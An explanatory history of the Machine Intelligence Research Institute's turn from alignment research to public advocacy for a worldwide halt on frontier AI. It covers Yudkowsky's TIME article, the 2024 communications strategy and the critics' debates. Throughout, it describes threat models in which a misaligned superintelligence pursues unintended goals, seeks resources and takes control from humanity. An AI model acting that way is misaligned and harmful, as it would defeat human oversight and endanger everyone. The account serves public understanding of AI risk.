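# MIRI's public explainers on superintelligence since its 2024 communications strategy

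## MIRI before 2024, and why it turned from research to public argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose staff work to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. For about two decades its researchers worked mainly on how to make very capable AI systems safe, and they wrote mostly for people who might join them. In 2023 they began addressing governments and the general public, and in January 2024 they announced that this would probably take priority over research. Their message is that nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, that building one would most likely kill everyone, and that governments should stop its development.

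Yudkowsky chairs MIRI's board. Nate Soares, its president, is a former Google software engineer who wrote most of the institute's mathematical research agenda. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, joined in 2012 straight after a master's degree in engineering, according to MIRI's *Our Team* page.

### Superintelligence, alignment and extinction risk

MIRI's staff use *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) for AI that substantially surpasses humanity in every strategically important activity, such as research, engineering, persuasion and planning. A chess program on a phone can beat any grandmaster, and a superintelligence would have a similar advantage over people in all those activities. Many of the texts also use the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which means AI with something like the broad problem-solving ability of a human being. *Why AI Safety?*, a page from MIRI's research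 years, points out that people did not evolve separate faculties for physics, software and heart surgery, but use one general ability for all of them. It adds that an AI could have that ability without consciousness or emotions.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and a system that pursues other goals is misaligned. The same problem arises in management. If a company wants satisfied customers but pays call-centre staff by the number of calls they finish, staff will hang up early, even though they may know what the company wants.

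*Extinction risk* is the risk that AI kills every human being. MIRI's staff often write "x-risk", short for existential risk, which can also cover outcomes about as bad. An AI could cause such outcomes without malice, just as a builder who clears a field for a car park destroys the ants' nests in it without having anything against ants. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) gave US senators a larger example, the mass extinction of other species that humans have caused over the last 10,000 years simply because human goals happened to conflict with theirs.

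### Two decades of research

MIRI's founders began with nearly the opposite of its present aim. According to MIRI's own history, they set up the organization, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. He soon decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem, an early name for alignment.

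From about 2006 to 2012 the staff mostly built an audience and a community. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI. LessWrong, the online forum where MIRI's staff and many of their closest critics still argue, grew out of those posts. In 2013 the institute took its present name and concentrated on mathematical research, which it called "agent foundations". Soares wrote the overview of that programme in 2014 and a paper on "corrigibility", the property of an AI system that lets its operators correct it, in 2015.

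The researchers explained their reasoning in *Why AI Safety?*. They thought that people could align only a small fraction of the many possible designs for smarter-than-human AI, and that developers would find one of these only if they understood in some principled way how their systems reason. They therefore thought it most useful to supply the theory early. They thought that such AI might be 15 years away or 150. They hoped that a research community would form and agree on good practice, that it would first solve an easier version of alignment for limited systems, and that humanity could then take its time over the full problem.

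In 2017 MIRI's leaders became more worried that time was short and began a second, more engineering-heavy line of research. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares described it as an attempt to find a new and practicable basis for AI that people could align, without using gradient descent. Gradient descent, the procedure behind today's machine learning, adjusts a network's numbers in small steps to improve its output. He wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Outsiders can hardly judge why, because MIRI adopted a policy in 2018 of keeping much of its research private by default, for fear of misuse, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee called the agent foundations work a clear success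 and said the later push was the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

### Why the researchers lost hope

MIRI turned away from research because its leaders came to believe that the whole field would be too late, not just because one project had failed. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' guesses of the time until AGI had a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6, and one researcher said 52. These researchers had joined MIRI because they thought the matter urgent, but their guesses are still far from "15 years or 150".

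Bourgon told the senators that engineers today grow AI systems more than they build them. They write a learning algorithm and feed it data, which produces trillions of numbers. Those numbers determine the system's behaviour, but nobody can tell what it will do by reading them. He thought that aligning a smarter-than-human system would require at least a deep understanding of how it works. MIRI's staff also judged that most other alignment researchers were working on side problems or assuming the central difficulties away. "The Problem" later made this case at length. Bourgon thought a large effort would eventually solve alignment, plausibly over several generations.

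Yudkowsky wrote more starkly in late 2021, "I consider the present gameboard to look incredibly grim." In April 2022 he published "Death with Dignity" on LessWrong, which presented itself, partly as an April Fools' joke, as MIRI's new strategy, though its pessimism was real. A reader's reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarised the claim as that humanity was very likely doomed and should still do what it could to improve its odds. The reply accepted that for the sake of argument but objected that the framing seemed depressing and likely to make people work less well.

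### 2023: the first public steps

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and within months people far outside the field were talking about extinction from AI. On 29 March 2023, a group of scientists and technology figures published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME the same day, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he respected those who had signed but had not done so himself because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

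He instead asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. In passages that readers copied to a forum thread, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he also wanted states to shut down the large computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use for training and lower the cap over time, and track all GPUs sold (the chips companies use to train AI). He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

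The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing, according to Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications staff. Most of the argument in the forum thread was about the airstrike line. Defenders said Yudkowsky was only being frank about what enforcing a treaty means, and pointed to Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which started a war. A critic answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, which is no guide to bombing China. Another commenter said that risking nuclear war makes sense to someone who puts the chance of doom above 99 percent, as this commenter took Yudkowsky to do, and looks insane to someone who puts it below 20 percent. I think that is right, and so the policy could be no more persuasive than Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance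 of doom.

One participant tried the TIME article on four friends with no connection to the field. The first could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone but was willing to defer to experts and slow down. The second thought safeguards were sensible but found the article overwrought and its argument missing steps. Four friends are too few to show how TIME's readers reacted, but explainers written for the public would have to address these complaints.

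A few weeks later Yudkowsky gave a six-minute talk at the TED conference, at a few days' notice and without slides. "I consider myself to have failed," he said of his two decades on the problem (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). He compared a conflict with a smarter AI to a game against Stockfish, a leading chess program. He could not predict its moves, or he would play as well himself, but he could predict that it would win. He also spoke of a "first critical try". Scientists normally learn from failed attempts, he said, but people who fail to align a superintelligence die and get no second attempt. He proposed the same remedy as in the article and said that he did not expect it to happen.

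A much milder statement won wider support among scientists. On 30 May, the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit separate from MIRI, announced a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Meta's leaders did not sign. The stated purpose of the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* was to make the worry easier to voice and to show how many experts shared it. It proposed no policy, which helps to explain why the chief executives of companies building the technology could sign it.

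On 6 December Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a closed Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) said the goal was to discuss long-term risks soberly without causing panic. He also asked each guest for their "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Bourgon's written statement was calmer and more practical than the TIME article. He said that current systems posed no existential threat, but that extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. He asked for a registry of advanced chips, mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities, eventually an office to license frontier development, and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

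Other guests rejected the premise. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that people predicting doom offered little or no data, and warned that licensing would protect large companies and help China. He also claimed that the industry had recently solved the problem of models nobody can explain. He offered no evidence, and Hinton had just told a television interviewer the opposite. According to attendees in the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* report, the panel was divided.

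### The January 2024 update

In the first days of 2024, MIRI published Bourgon's "2024 Mission and Strategy Update", which set three objectives: policy, communications and research. The policy objective was to raise the chance that major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If they were unwilling to halt, Bourgon wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. The communications objective was to explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy goal. Research would continue, but Bourgon expected it to be a lower priority than the other two.

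Bourgon explained that MIRI had less faith than before that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. The public and politicians had also reacted more reasonably than MIRI had predicted, as the TIME article and the Senate forum seemed to show. Bourgon still thought it very unlikely that policy work would save humanity, but he rated every other plan he knew of lower. MIRI's staff would consider it an enormous tragedy if superintelligence were never built, and Yudkowsky and Soares thought that people should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to their smarter successors.

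MIRI had already changed leaders. In October 2023 it announced that Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, had taken over from Soares, on a trial basis in February and officially in June. Soares wrote that morale had been low, that he had seen few hopeful paths, and that Bourgon was better placed to use the new political openings. The institute also hired Lisa Thiergart to manage research and Gretta Duleba, a former Google engineering manager who had become a relationship counsellor, to run communications.

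Thiergart dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought research was MIRI's real advantage beyond the short term, and that empirical arguments aimed at government scientists and laboratory leaders were scarcer than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

Most early commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, welcomed the change. One had hoped for it for a while, but wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge and their optimism about alignment could learn a job that required quite different skills. Another asked how confident Bourgon was that a foundational research organisation could make a difference in policy. A third predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only put people off technical work. Some also complained about style. One, who had found Bourgon grounded and reasonable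 on a podcast, hoped he could nudge Yudkowsky the same way.

Commenters on LessWrong doubted the premise. One estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, which is thin evidence that the problem is out of reach. Another, who had argued with MIRI since 2011, recalled that it had once been overconfident about solving alignment quickly and suspected that it was now overconfident about the difficulty. This critic put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about one half. They still supported a pause, but worried that a widely publicized mistake would discredit everyone else asking for one.

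A MIRI staff member replied that the institute had to lead with what it believed. They added that policymakers could far more easily verify the weaker claim, that alignment is unsolved and experts disagree about how to solve it, than the claim that a solution is generations away. The staff member also admitted that MIRI was still working out how best to explain its views to different audiences. In the communications strategy it published in May 2024, MIRI said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI.

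## The May 2024 communications strategy

On 29 May 2024 MIRI published *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, in which Gretta Duleba explained what her team wanted to achieve by addressing the public, and how. The January update had set three objectives for the whole institute, but Duleba's team had only one, which was to convince the major powers to shut down development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, worldwide before it was too late.

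### Why politicians had to understand the danger

Duleba argued that politicians form coalitions by trading concessions, so a bill meant to keep humanity alive would probably end up as an ineffective compromise. She thought they would insist on a strong law only if they understood that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, "including their children", and that if they did understand, they would pass and enforce such laws. Until then, MIRI's smaller request was that governments and AI companies prepare the off-switch Bourgon had described in January.

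Politicians probably will not pass drastic laws against a danger they do not understand, but understanding it may not be enough. A senator could accept everything MIRI's staff believe and still doubt that China would stop too. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk kept building AI. They have commercial motives that a senator lacks, and they may think the danger is much smaller than MIRI does, but they show that people can take the risk seriously without wanting a halt.

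The *Overton window* is the range of ideas that a politician can support without seeming extreme. A worldwide halt was far outside it in 2024. Campaigners usually try to move the window a little at a time, but Duleba wrote, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it."

In the LessWrong comments on MIRI's post, several readers asked what a halt was for. One noted that AI improves through both bigger systems and better algorithms, and that algorithms were improving at least as fast as the systems were growing. Researchers mostly test new algorithms in small training runs, so if governments banned only runs larger than the current record, progress would continue at half its speed or more, and the ban would at most double the time left.

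Duleba answered that policymakers who really understood the problem could adapt the rules as the technology changed. She also hoped that a little extra time might be enough to get some form of human enhancement working, as Yudkowsky and Soares wanted. She admitted that MIRI's proposals were "an incredible longshot". When a reader objected that the strategy should have made this clear, she said "we mostly just expect to die" and called the objection reasonable.

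Another reader asked whether the halt would cover armies and spy agencies, since most proposed rules applied only to companies. Duleba said it would. The reader worried about an arms race and pointed out that, after the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, the nuclear powers did not cut their arsenals until the Cold War was ending. A treaty that keeps new countries out of a race can leave those already in it free to speed up.

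### Four kinds of reader

Duleba's main audience was policymakers and their staff, because they can pass the laws MIRI wants. Some lack the background to check MIRI's claims, so she also wanted to reach their advisers. She was most hopeful about those used to thinking carefully about risk, especially those with experience in national security. She did not expect to convince most of the people officials recognise as AI experts, or think she needed to. The general public mattered because elected politicians want to please voters. She thought public discussion of a halt would help even if most voters disliked the idea.

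Most of the material for these three audiences would be introductory, but Duleba did not want to abandon technical readers. She thought they were MIRI's most committed advocates and the least likely to fall for a charismatic opposing campaign. She also thought only they could hold MIRI to a high standard, and she described arguing with them as putting MIRI on trial.

Matthew Barnett, who had argued against MIRI's views for years, began the criticism in the comments. He wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80 percent unless the world paused, while he put it below 20 percent. He complained that their arguments relied on analogies and vague claims and, above all, rarely led to new predictions that people could check before the disaster. He argued that a theory good enough to justify such confidence about doom should also predict something surprising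 beforehand.

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answered that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. Readers gave the examples of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute, which will almost certainly decay within an hour though nobody can say exactly when, and the climate of 2100, which scientists can estimate without knowing the weather two months from now. Others replied that climate scientists also make predictions for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before then. Barnett agreed that some endpoints are predictable. He said chemists can predict how a reaction will end because they have strong theory and evidence that it settles into a stable state, but he had seen no comparable argument that AI development must settle into a state in which all humans are dead.

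Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose detailed predictions Barnett respected, defended MIRI in part. He thought that MIRI's theory and the more optimistic ones make the same predictions until it is nearly too late. That is unfortunate for everyone, but it is no more evidence against MIRI than against the optimists. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that MIRI must be wrong, but it does not explain what could justify 80 percent confidence. This is a problem for a campaign aimed at politicians, who would have to act on the forecast before events could confirm it.

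Barnett opposed a halt even though he estimated the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent this century and about 1 percent in the next five years. He expected AI to make people now alive much healthier and richer. He thought a pause would mostly delay the technology without making it safer, and that a government strong enough to enforce one worldwide would itself be dangerous.

Another commenter reasoned that a five-year pause would be worth it even if it only cut the risk from 5 percent to 4. One percent of eight billion people is 80 million lives. But about 300 million people die every five years, so if AI could have prevented more than about a quarter of those deaths, the pause would cause more deaths than it prevented. Someone who also counts future generations would still favour the pause. Part of the disagreement with MIRI is therefore about whose lives to count, which better evidence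 about AI would not settle.

### Three reasons for speaking bluntly

Several people had told Duleba that MIRI should be more diplomatic, stay within the range of respectable opinion, and save up its credibility instead of wasting it on seeming weird. She thought they meant well but did not take their advice, for three reasons.

Other organisations already took the moderate approach. Duleba wrote that many people in those organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave a watered-down version in public, which left a gap that MIRI could fill. Outsiders cannot check what people say in private, but a commenter who followed AI policy had noticed something similar. The commenter wrote that many American policymakers had heard that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but no clear argument about AI systems escaping human control.

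Filling the gap may still harm the moderates. Before Duleba published, tlevin had argued in *tlevin's shortform* that the more effective people in Washington usually look for small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later. Policymakers have little time, so they judge ideas quickly by signs of credibility and consensus. If they hear an extreme proposal first, they may dismiss everyone on the same side as unreasonable. tlevin knew of little systematic evidence for either approach and allowed that a movement might need both.

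A later essay, *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, defends candour on different grounds. People who water down their views assume that they can predict and steer public opinion, and the essay argues that they usually cannot. This is a good reason to say what one believes, but also a reason to doubt anyone, including MIRI, who expects blunt speech to shatter the Overton window.

Duleba thought that people know when politicians are manipulating them, and that a group speaking plainly would come across as sincere. A commenter asked why the experts who recommend caution disagree, since they must also know that voters discount political talk. The commenter wanted the advantage of speaking plainly weighed against the chance that people would ignore MIRI, turn against it or start dividing along party lines. Someone on MIRI's side replied that slowly building political connections suits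 some causes, but this one needs several countries to act with unprecedented speed on an idea most people find strange. The commenter answered that AI was not yet a partisan issue, and that this was a reason to be more careful.

Sincerity also doesn't distinguish MIRI from groups that are sincere and wrong. One critic wrote that every movement, including those of lunatics, believes people only need to "get it", and that MIRI would be ridiculed as doomsday cults are. A defender replied that the basic idea already makes sense to most people, because they would feel threatened if a more capable alien species arrived. The critic pointed out that much of the world believes it regularly communicates with God, a non-human intelligence it considers benevolent. The critic advised starting with people's existing worries, such as jobs, privacy and fake images. The defender thought that mixing those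 worries with extinction would only confuse the message.

**A mild message can't justify a request as big as closing the AI industry.** Duleba called this probably the most important reason, and it is also the strongest. A politician who has heard only that AI needs better testing has no reason to vote to close the industry, so a group that wants it closed has to explain at some point that it expects everyone to die otherwise.

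One commenter said that an institute asking the world to shut down an industry should be publishing research that other scientists accept. Others replied that few policies of any kind rest on scientific consensus. The halt would also have to be worldwide, and a single major power could ruin it by refusing to take part. One reader feared that blunt argument would harden opponents as well as supporters, and suggested that MIRI try to raise the lowest level of concern in the population and worry less about the average.

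Duleba accepted that people might "discount" or "uninvite" MIRI at first, but expected it to keep a reputation for honesty. She wrote that her team was new to this work and was very likely making mistakes. Before she joined MIRI, she helped edit the TIME article. She has since called its wording about airstrikes a mistake, because nobody involved foresaw how readers would take it.

### Would AI kill literally everyone?

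Some readers asked whether MIRI's central claim was as candid as MIRI had promised to be. One agreed that a takeover by misaligned AI would be terrible, but thought it would probably not kill everyone, because an AI that cared about people even slightly might keep some alive, which would take only a tiny part of its resources. This reader estimated that if such an AI gained full control, there was a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 50 percent chance that more than a billion people would die or suffer something as bad. MIRI's leaders had mentioned odd exceptions, such as an AI that stores copies of human minds and later sells them to aliens. The reader wanted MIRI to defend the word "everyone" properly or to say that AI would kill a high fraction of humanity.

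Someone suggested "AIs might violently takeover the world" instead. Duleba thought this sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which brave humans fight back, whereas she wanted to convey a total loss of control. She doubted that readers would find the aliens reassuring and did not want to spend "weirdness points" on them. Another commenter immediately noticed that her strategy had rejected this kind of advice.

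That criticism is fair, but it does not show that MIRI was misleading anyone. A staff member replied that they would not feel comfortable saying AI will kill everyone if they thought some people would probably survive. In another comment, someone from MIRI's side promised to change the message if that estimate changed, even if the new message was less forceful. MIRI's staff seem to say what they believe but, like other campaigners, leave out what they think would distract people. That is a more modest standard than "simply telling the truth as we know it", the phrase Duleba used in the strategy.

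### Rock and wave

MIRI had tried opinion articles, podcasts and interviews with journalists, and hoped to add books, videos and perhaps a film. Duleba found it hard to measure which of these worked, so she planned to keep using all of them. She divided the output into *rock* content, such as a website or a book, which should stay useful for years, and *wave* content, such as a television appearance or a social media post, which responds to the news and is soon forgotten. Marketers usually call the durable kind "evergreen", but Duleba told a reader that she made up her own names after months of stress dreams about drowning in the news cycle.

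The two kinds are supposed to support each other. Suppose a teacher who has never thought about superintelligence hears someone from MIRI on the radio and looks up the institute that evening. Its website answers her first questions, and she buys the book it recommends. The book worries her, but she has a job and children, and she would stop thinking about it within a month if she hadn't subscribed to the newsletter, which reminds her every few weeks. When AI is next in the news, she sends a link to her sister, who is also new to the subject.

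MIRI could lose the teacher at any of these points. The radio station might have called when nobody was free to speak, or the website might have assumed that she knew what alignment was. Duleba drew the cycle to find such gaps, and concluded that almost every part of it needed work. She decided to start with rock content, where she thought the effort would do the most good over time.

Her team was exploring three projects: a new website to make the basic case to newcomers and show that MIRI was credible, "a short, powerful book" for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out. The division makes sense, because an argument short enough for a busy politician will always leave some objections unanswered. But it only works if the people who have those objections go on to read the reference.

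The choice had drawbacks. Duleba told readers that MIRI was still weak at commenting on current events and was turning down most press requests. Her recent hires preferred durable work. A member of her team, replying to Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, also said that more effort was going into rock content and that MIRI's status as a tax-exempt charity limited its work in Washington.

### What MIRI left to others

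Duleba also said that her team would not organise protests or other grassroots campaigns, because these did not suit its strengths and other groups were making progress with them. Some staff protested as individuals. One reader welcomed the decision because the only protests they had seen seemed designed to annoy everyone watching. A member of MIRI's staff disagreed that protests had to be like this and recalled a video of one, probably in Europe, where the speakers were calm and sensible.

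MIRI also wasn't planning to demonstrate frightening things that AI can do. Duleba supported the people already working on such demonstrations, but she thought that nobody can really demonstrate the abilities that worry MIRI most, and that "by the time they can, it will be too late". Barnett's complaint applies here too. If decisive evidence can only come too late, MIRI has to persuade people by argument alone, and other people's demonstrations can show only milder versions of the danger.

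Finally, the team would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous. His time, energy and endurance already limited what MIRI could do, and Duleba wanted to find another spokesperson. One reader suggested someone like the science presenter Neil deGrasse Tyson, but smarter and wrong less often. Duleba said that the job was hard and that a great candidate would be difficult to find. MIRI eventually chose one of its own leaders. According to a reply posted in the same thread during the 2025 book tour, Soares was the new spokesperson and was doing far more interviews than Yudkowsky.

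### Reaching Washington

One reader pressed Duleba on how the material would reach its intended audience. The reader said that busy policymakers and national security officials often read only what bears directly on their work or comes from someone they respect, so they might never open MIRI's explanations, however good. MIRI might also answer the wrong objections. Its staff live in the Bay Area, where they are under pressure to argue with libertarians, employees of AI companies and people who want AI to advance faster. Officials in Washington talk about AI quite differently, and an essay that settles a debate on LessWrong might answer none of their questions.

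Duleba agreed and said that her team was recruiting test readers from suitable audiences, and that other people would mostly deliver the finished work to officials. She declined the reader's request for more detail. Lisa Thiergart's team handled questions about drafting laws or designing a treaty. The strategy named policymakers as its main audience, but the writers did not control how their work would reach them.

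Duleba also asked people who had known about the danger for years to talk to their friends and families about it, find out where their listeners got stuck, and tell MIRI what happened. She was more interested in these reports than in predictions of how people might react. A good collection of such reports would have been better evidence than anything in the comment thread, where almost everyone was guessing about readers unlike themselves.

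The communications team had only two members at the start of 2024, according to MIRI's later review of the year: Rob Bensinger, who had done most of this work alone since 2014, and Duleba, who had gone full-time in September 2023. Three more people had joined by the time Duleba answered questions about the strategy. She wanted people who wrote extremely well, used only valid arguments and shared MIRI's views, and few candidates did all three. She had found it easier to explain the risk to a good writer than to teach someone who already believed in the risk to write well.

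Duleba joked that the only measure of success that mattered was whether humanity survived. For 2024, she hoped that new staff would be able to write for MIRI without supervision, more people would use the new website, and allies would say MIRI's materials had helped them in policy conversations. She would count it as a failure if the team was still waiting on a few key people, the book was stuck, or the new website was worse than the old one.

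## Writing the new website and the Briefing, mid-2024 to early 2025

When Duleba's team started on a new website, the old one still described the research institute that MIRI used to be. The homepage opened with "foundational mathematical research" and a list of papers such as *Logical Induction*. In 2024 Roko looked on the site for MIRI's current work and found a workshop from 2018 and some papers from 2015. A newcomer to the site would have learned more about MIRI's mathematics than about why Yudkowsky was frightened of AI.

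The team meant to launch the replacement in 2024, but it did not go online until February 2025. In MIRI's review of its communications work that year, Mitchell Howe, one of the new writers, said that the team had trouble with web developers and changed its strategy partway through, but that the biggest difficulty was the text.

### Disagreement about what readers can follow

Duleba recruited three people in early 2024. Harlan Stewart joined in February as a generalist, and Howe and Joe Rogero joined in late April as writers. Both writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to fairly ordinary audiences. Howe had taught high school English for nineteen years.

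Everyone at MIRI agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but Howe was surprised by how much they disagreed about who their readers were and how reaching them would lead to a halt. By spring Duleba had decided that this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. The senior staff had argued about AI for years, mostly with clever people close to their own circle, and knew the many ways such people can misread MIRI's arguments. The new writers knew people who struggle with technical arguments of any kind. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work.

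Suppose a draft contains the sentence "the AI will want more resources". A researcher used to hearing programmers object that software doesn't want anything would add that the AI needs no feelings, only a tendency to act in whatever way achieves its goal. A teacher would agree that the addition is correct, but would notice that half the class stopped reading partway through it. Both are right about the readers they know, and a public website has to serve both groups. The finished Briefing includes a sentence of this sort, explaining that an AI could be dangerous without any human-style desire for dominance.

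The staff discussed these differences all year, in strategy sessions and at a retreat in August, and afterwards adjusted their priorities again on the advice of people who knew Washington. The discussions settled some of the disagreements, and the staff wanted evidence on the rest, so Rogero tried services that test messages quickly. Duleba wrote down how her colleagues thought the argument fitted together and where listeners reacted to it, then had long conversations with people whose knowledge of the subject varied. Howe reported that these conversations had confirmed some of her ideas, but that the team ended the year with new hypotheses it still had to test. The writers therefore had to finish the site without settling the question that had delayed them.

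Toward the end of 2024, before the team had finished writing, Duleba stepped back from managing it to work with Yudkowsky. Duncan Sabien, who already worked at MIRI, took over some of her duties.

A lack of money doesn't explain the delay. In *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), Alex Vermeer expected MIRI to spend $5.6 million that year and end it with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. MIRI had planned its first formal fundraiser since 2019 but decided it could wait.

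Vermeer mentioned "a new introductory resource for AI risk" among the projects under way, and a reader asked whether it had a public link. Another reader found it unusual that an annual review had barely any detail about the organisation's work, and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups. A member of the communications team agreed that the post was light on details. They wrote that much of the year had gone into "revving up" and that donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper appeal. Duleba had hoped that people would already be using the new website by then.

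### Howe's rules

About six months after leaving the classroom, Howe described the team's standards in *Communications in Hard Mode*, a post on MIRI's blog. In outline, the rules for anyone writing on MIRI's behalf were these:

- Speak plainly, even if it costs you respectability, and sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants.
- Write only what you believe. Don't repeat hearsay or invent explanations, and label your guesses as guesses.
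- Never use an argument that you know is weak.
- Ask for what you think is necessary. If you call for a halt that may last decades, you should mean it, and not be opening a negotiation over something smaller.
- Don't hide your intentions or rely on a plan that works only if people react to each other's reactions as you expect.
- Don't write for applause.
- Keep party politics out, including any phrase that would bring it to mind.

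Most campaigners routinely break several of these rules. They use whichever argument works on their audience, and they ask for more than they expect to get. MIRI's request for an off-switch, a smaller step than a halt, did not break the rule against haggling, because MIRI was open about its ultimate goal. It told readers that the off-switch was preparation for a halt, and that it hoped more people would support it than would support a full ban.

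Following the rules created a problem that Howe had not faced as a teacher. Howe tried to make MIRI's work engaging so that people would read it. But readers seldom meet writers who hold themselves to such rules, and may not notice when they do. The team feared that readers would see a lively, easy page as an attempt to charm them or sell them something, and would then discount its claims and look for a hidden motive.

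Readers who automatically halve whatever campaigners say will also halve an accurate warning, and think the danger is half as great as the writer believes. Dry, exact prose may avoid this suspicion, but most people won't finish it. Nobody at MIRI stopped Howe from writing engagingly, but the whole team struggled to keep its standards when writing for readers who would not work through dense passages.

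Howe answered that the team was "barely in the persuasion business at all", because it only showed people the facts as it understood them. Water flows downhill, Howe wrote, enough enriched uranium in one pile will go critical, and powerful AIs built with existing methods will pursue goals incompatible with human survival. Howe's answer is hard to accept, because physicists settled the first two claims long ago, while informed people still dispute the third, as Barnett had done in the comments on the strategy. Listing all three together is itself a way of persuading people, and the team's stated objective was to convince the major powers to shut down an industry.

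The standards also made the team slow. Howe admitted being disappointed by how little it had published, and explained that the team did not want to damage its credibility. In the review of the year, Howe said the team would probably err in the opposite direction in 2025, saying what needed to be said promptly even when the writers were not fully happy with the wording.

### When the site went online

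MIRI put the site online without much announcement and kept changing the pages as the first visitors commented. The main new texts were the long plain-language essay *The Problem* and the short summary *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*.

MIRI wrote much of this material well before it launched the site. A printable version of the Briefing is dated September 2024. The most recent dated event in the essay is OpenAI's release of o1-preview that same month, so the writers probably finished most of it soon afterwards. In December, however, MIRI's staff still described their introductory resource as in development.

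*The Problem* first appeared on MIRI's website in February, alongside a summary, according to a note on the copy that MIRI's staff posted on LessWrong in August 2025. This note is the clearest evidence for the launch. It fits Howe's review, which puts the launch "several weeks ago", and the history on MIRI's new About page, which lists the Briefing and the explainer under 2025.

Many of MIRI's followers probably learned about the essay later. In a mid-2025 newsletter, MIRI announced it as its "new go-to explainer", at least until the book came out in September. The essay was therefore MIRI's main introduction to the subject for only about seven months, and for much of that time MIRI had hardly advertised it.

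### From "a positive impact" to "human extinction"

The FAQ on MIRI's old website, which Bensinger last updated in September 2016, is still online. It covers some of the same topics as the new pages, but by the time MIRI wrote those, its position had changed on almost every point.

| | Old website | New website |
|---|---|---|
| What to expect | MIRI works to ensure that smarter-than-human AI "has a positive impact" | "The default consequence" of creating superintelligence "is human extinction" |
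| When | Even odds of human-level AI by 2048, with a fair chance that it arrives well after 2080 | Superintelligence in two or five years would be no surprise, and a wait of more than twenty would be |
| What goes wrong | People describe their goals badly, and the AI does exactly what they asked | Developers are far from being able to choose a superintelligence's goals at all |
| What to do | Begin mathematical research early | Stop development worldwide |

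The old dates came from a survey that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller sent in early 2013 to the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, 29 of whom replied. The median estimates for when a machine could do most human jobs as well as a typical person were a 10 percent chance by 2023, 50 percent by 2048 and 90 percent by 2080. Most of MIRI's researchers roughly agreed with the first two dates and thought the third might be much too early. By 2025 MIRI would have been surprised if superintelligence, a far more demanding standard than doing ordinary jobs, had not arrived by about 2045.

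The new essay gives a different explanation of what goes wrong. In the old answers, Bensinger quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compared the danger to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Midas got what he asked for, but he had worded his wish badly. In the new essay, MIRI's staff argued that developers are so far from controlling an AI's goals that they can't even make wishes. The Midas story is easier to tell, but it may leave people thinking that better instructions would solve the problem.

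In 2016 MIRI already expected AI to pass human ability quickly after reaching it, and warned that clear signs of danger might come only when it was too late to begin work on safety. It concluded that researchers should start early, and thought they could do useful work even if smarter-than-human AI was 50 or 100 years away. The Briefing makes the same objection to a "wait and see" approach, but concludes that people should stop building.

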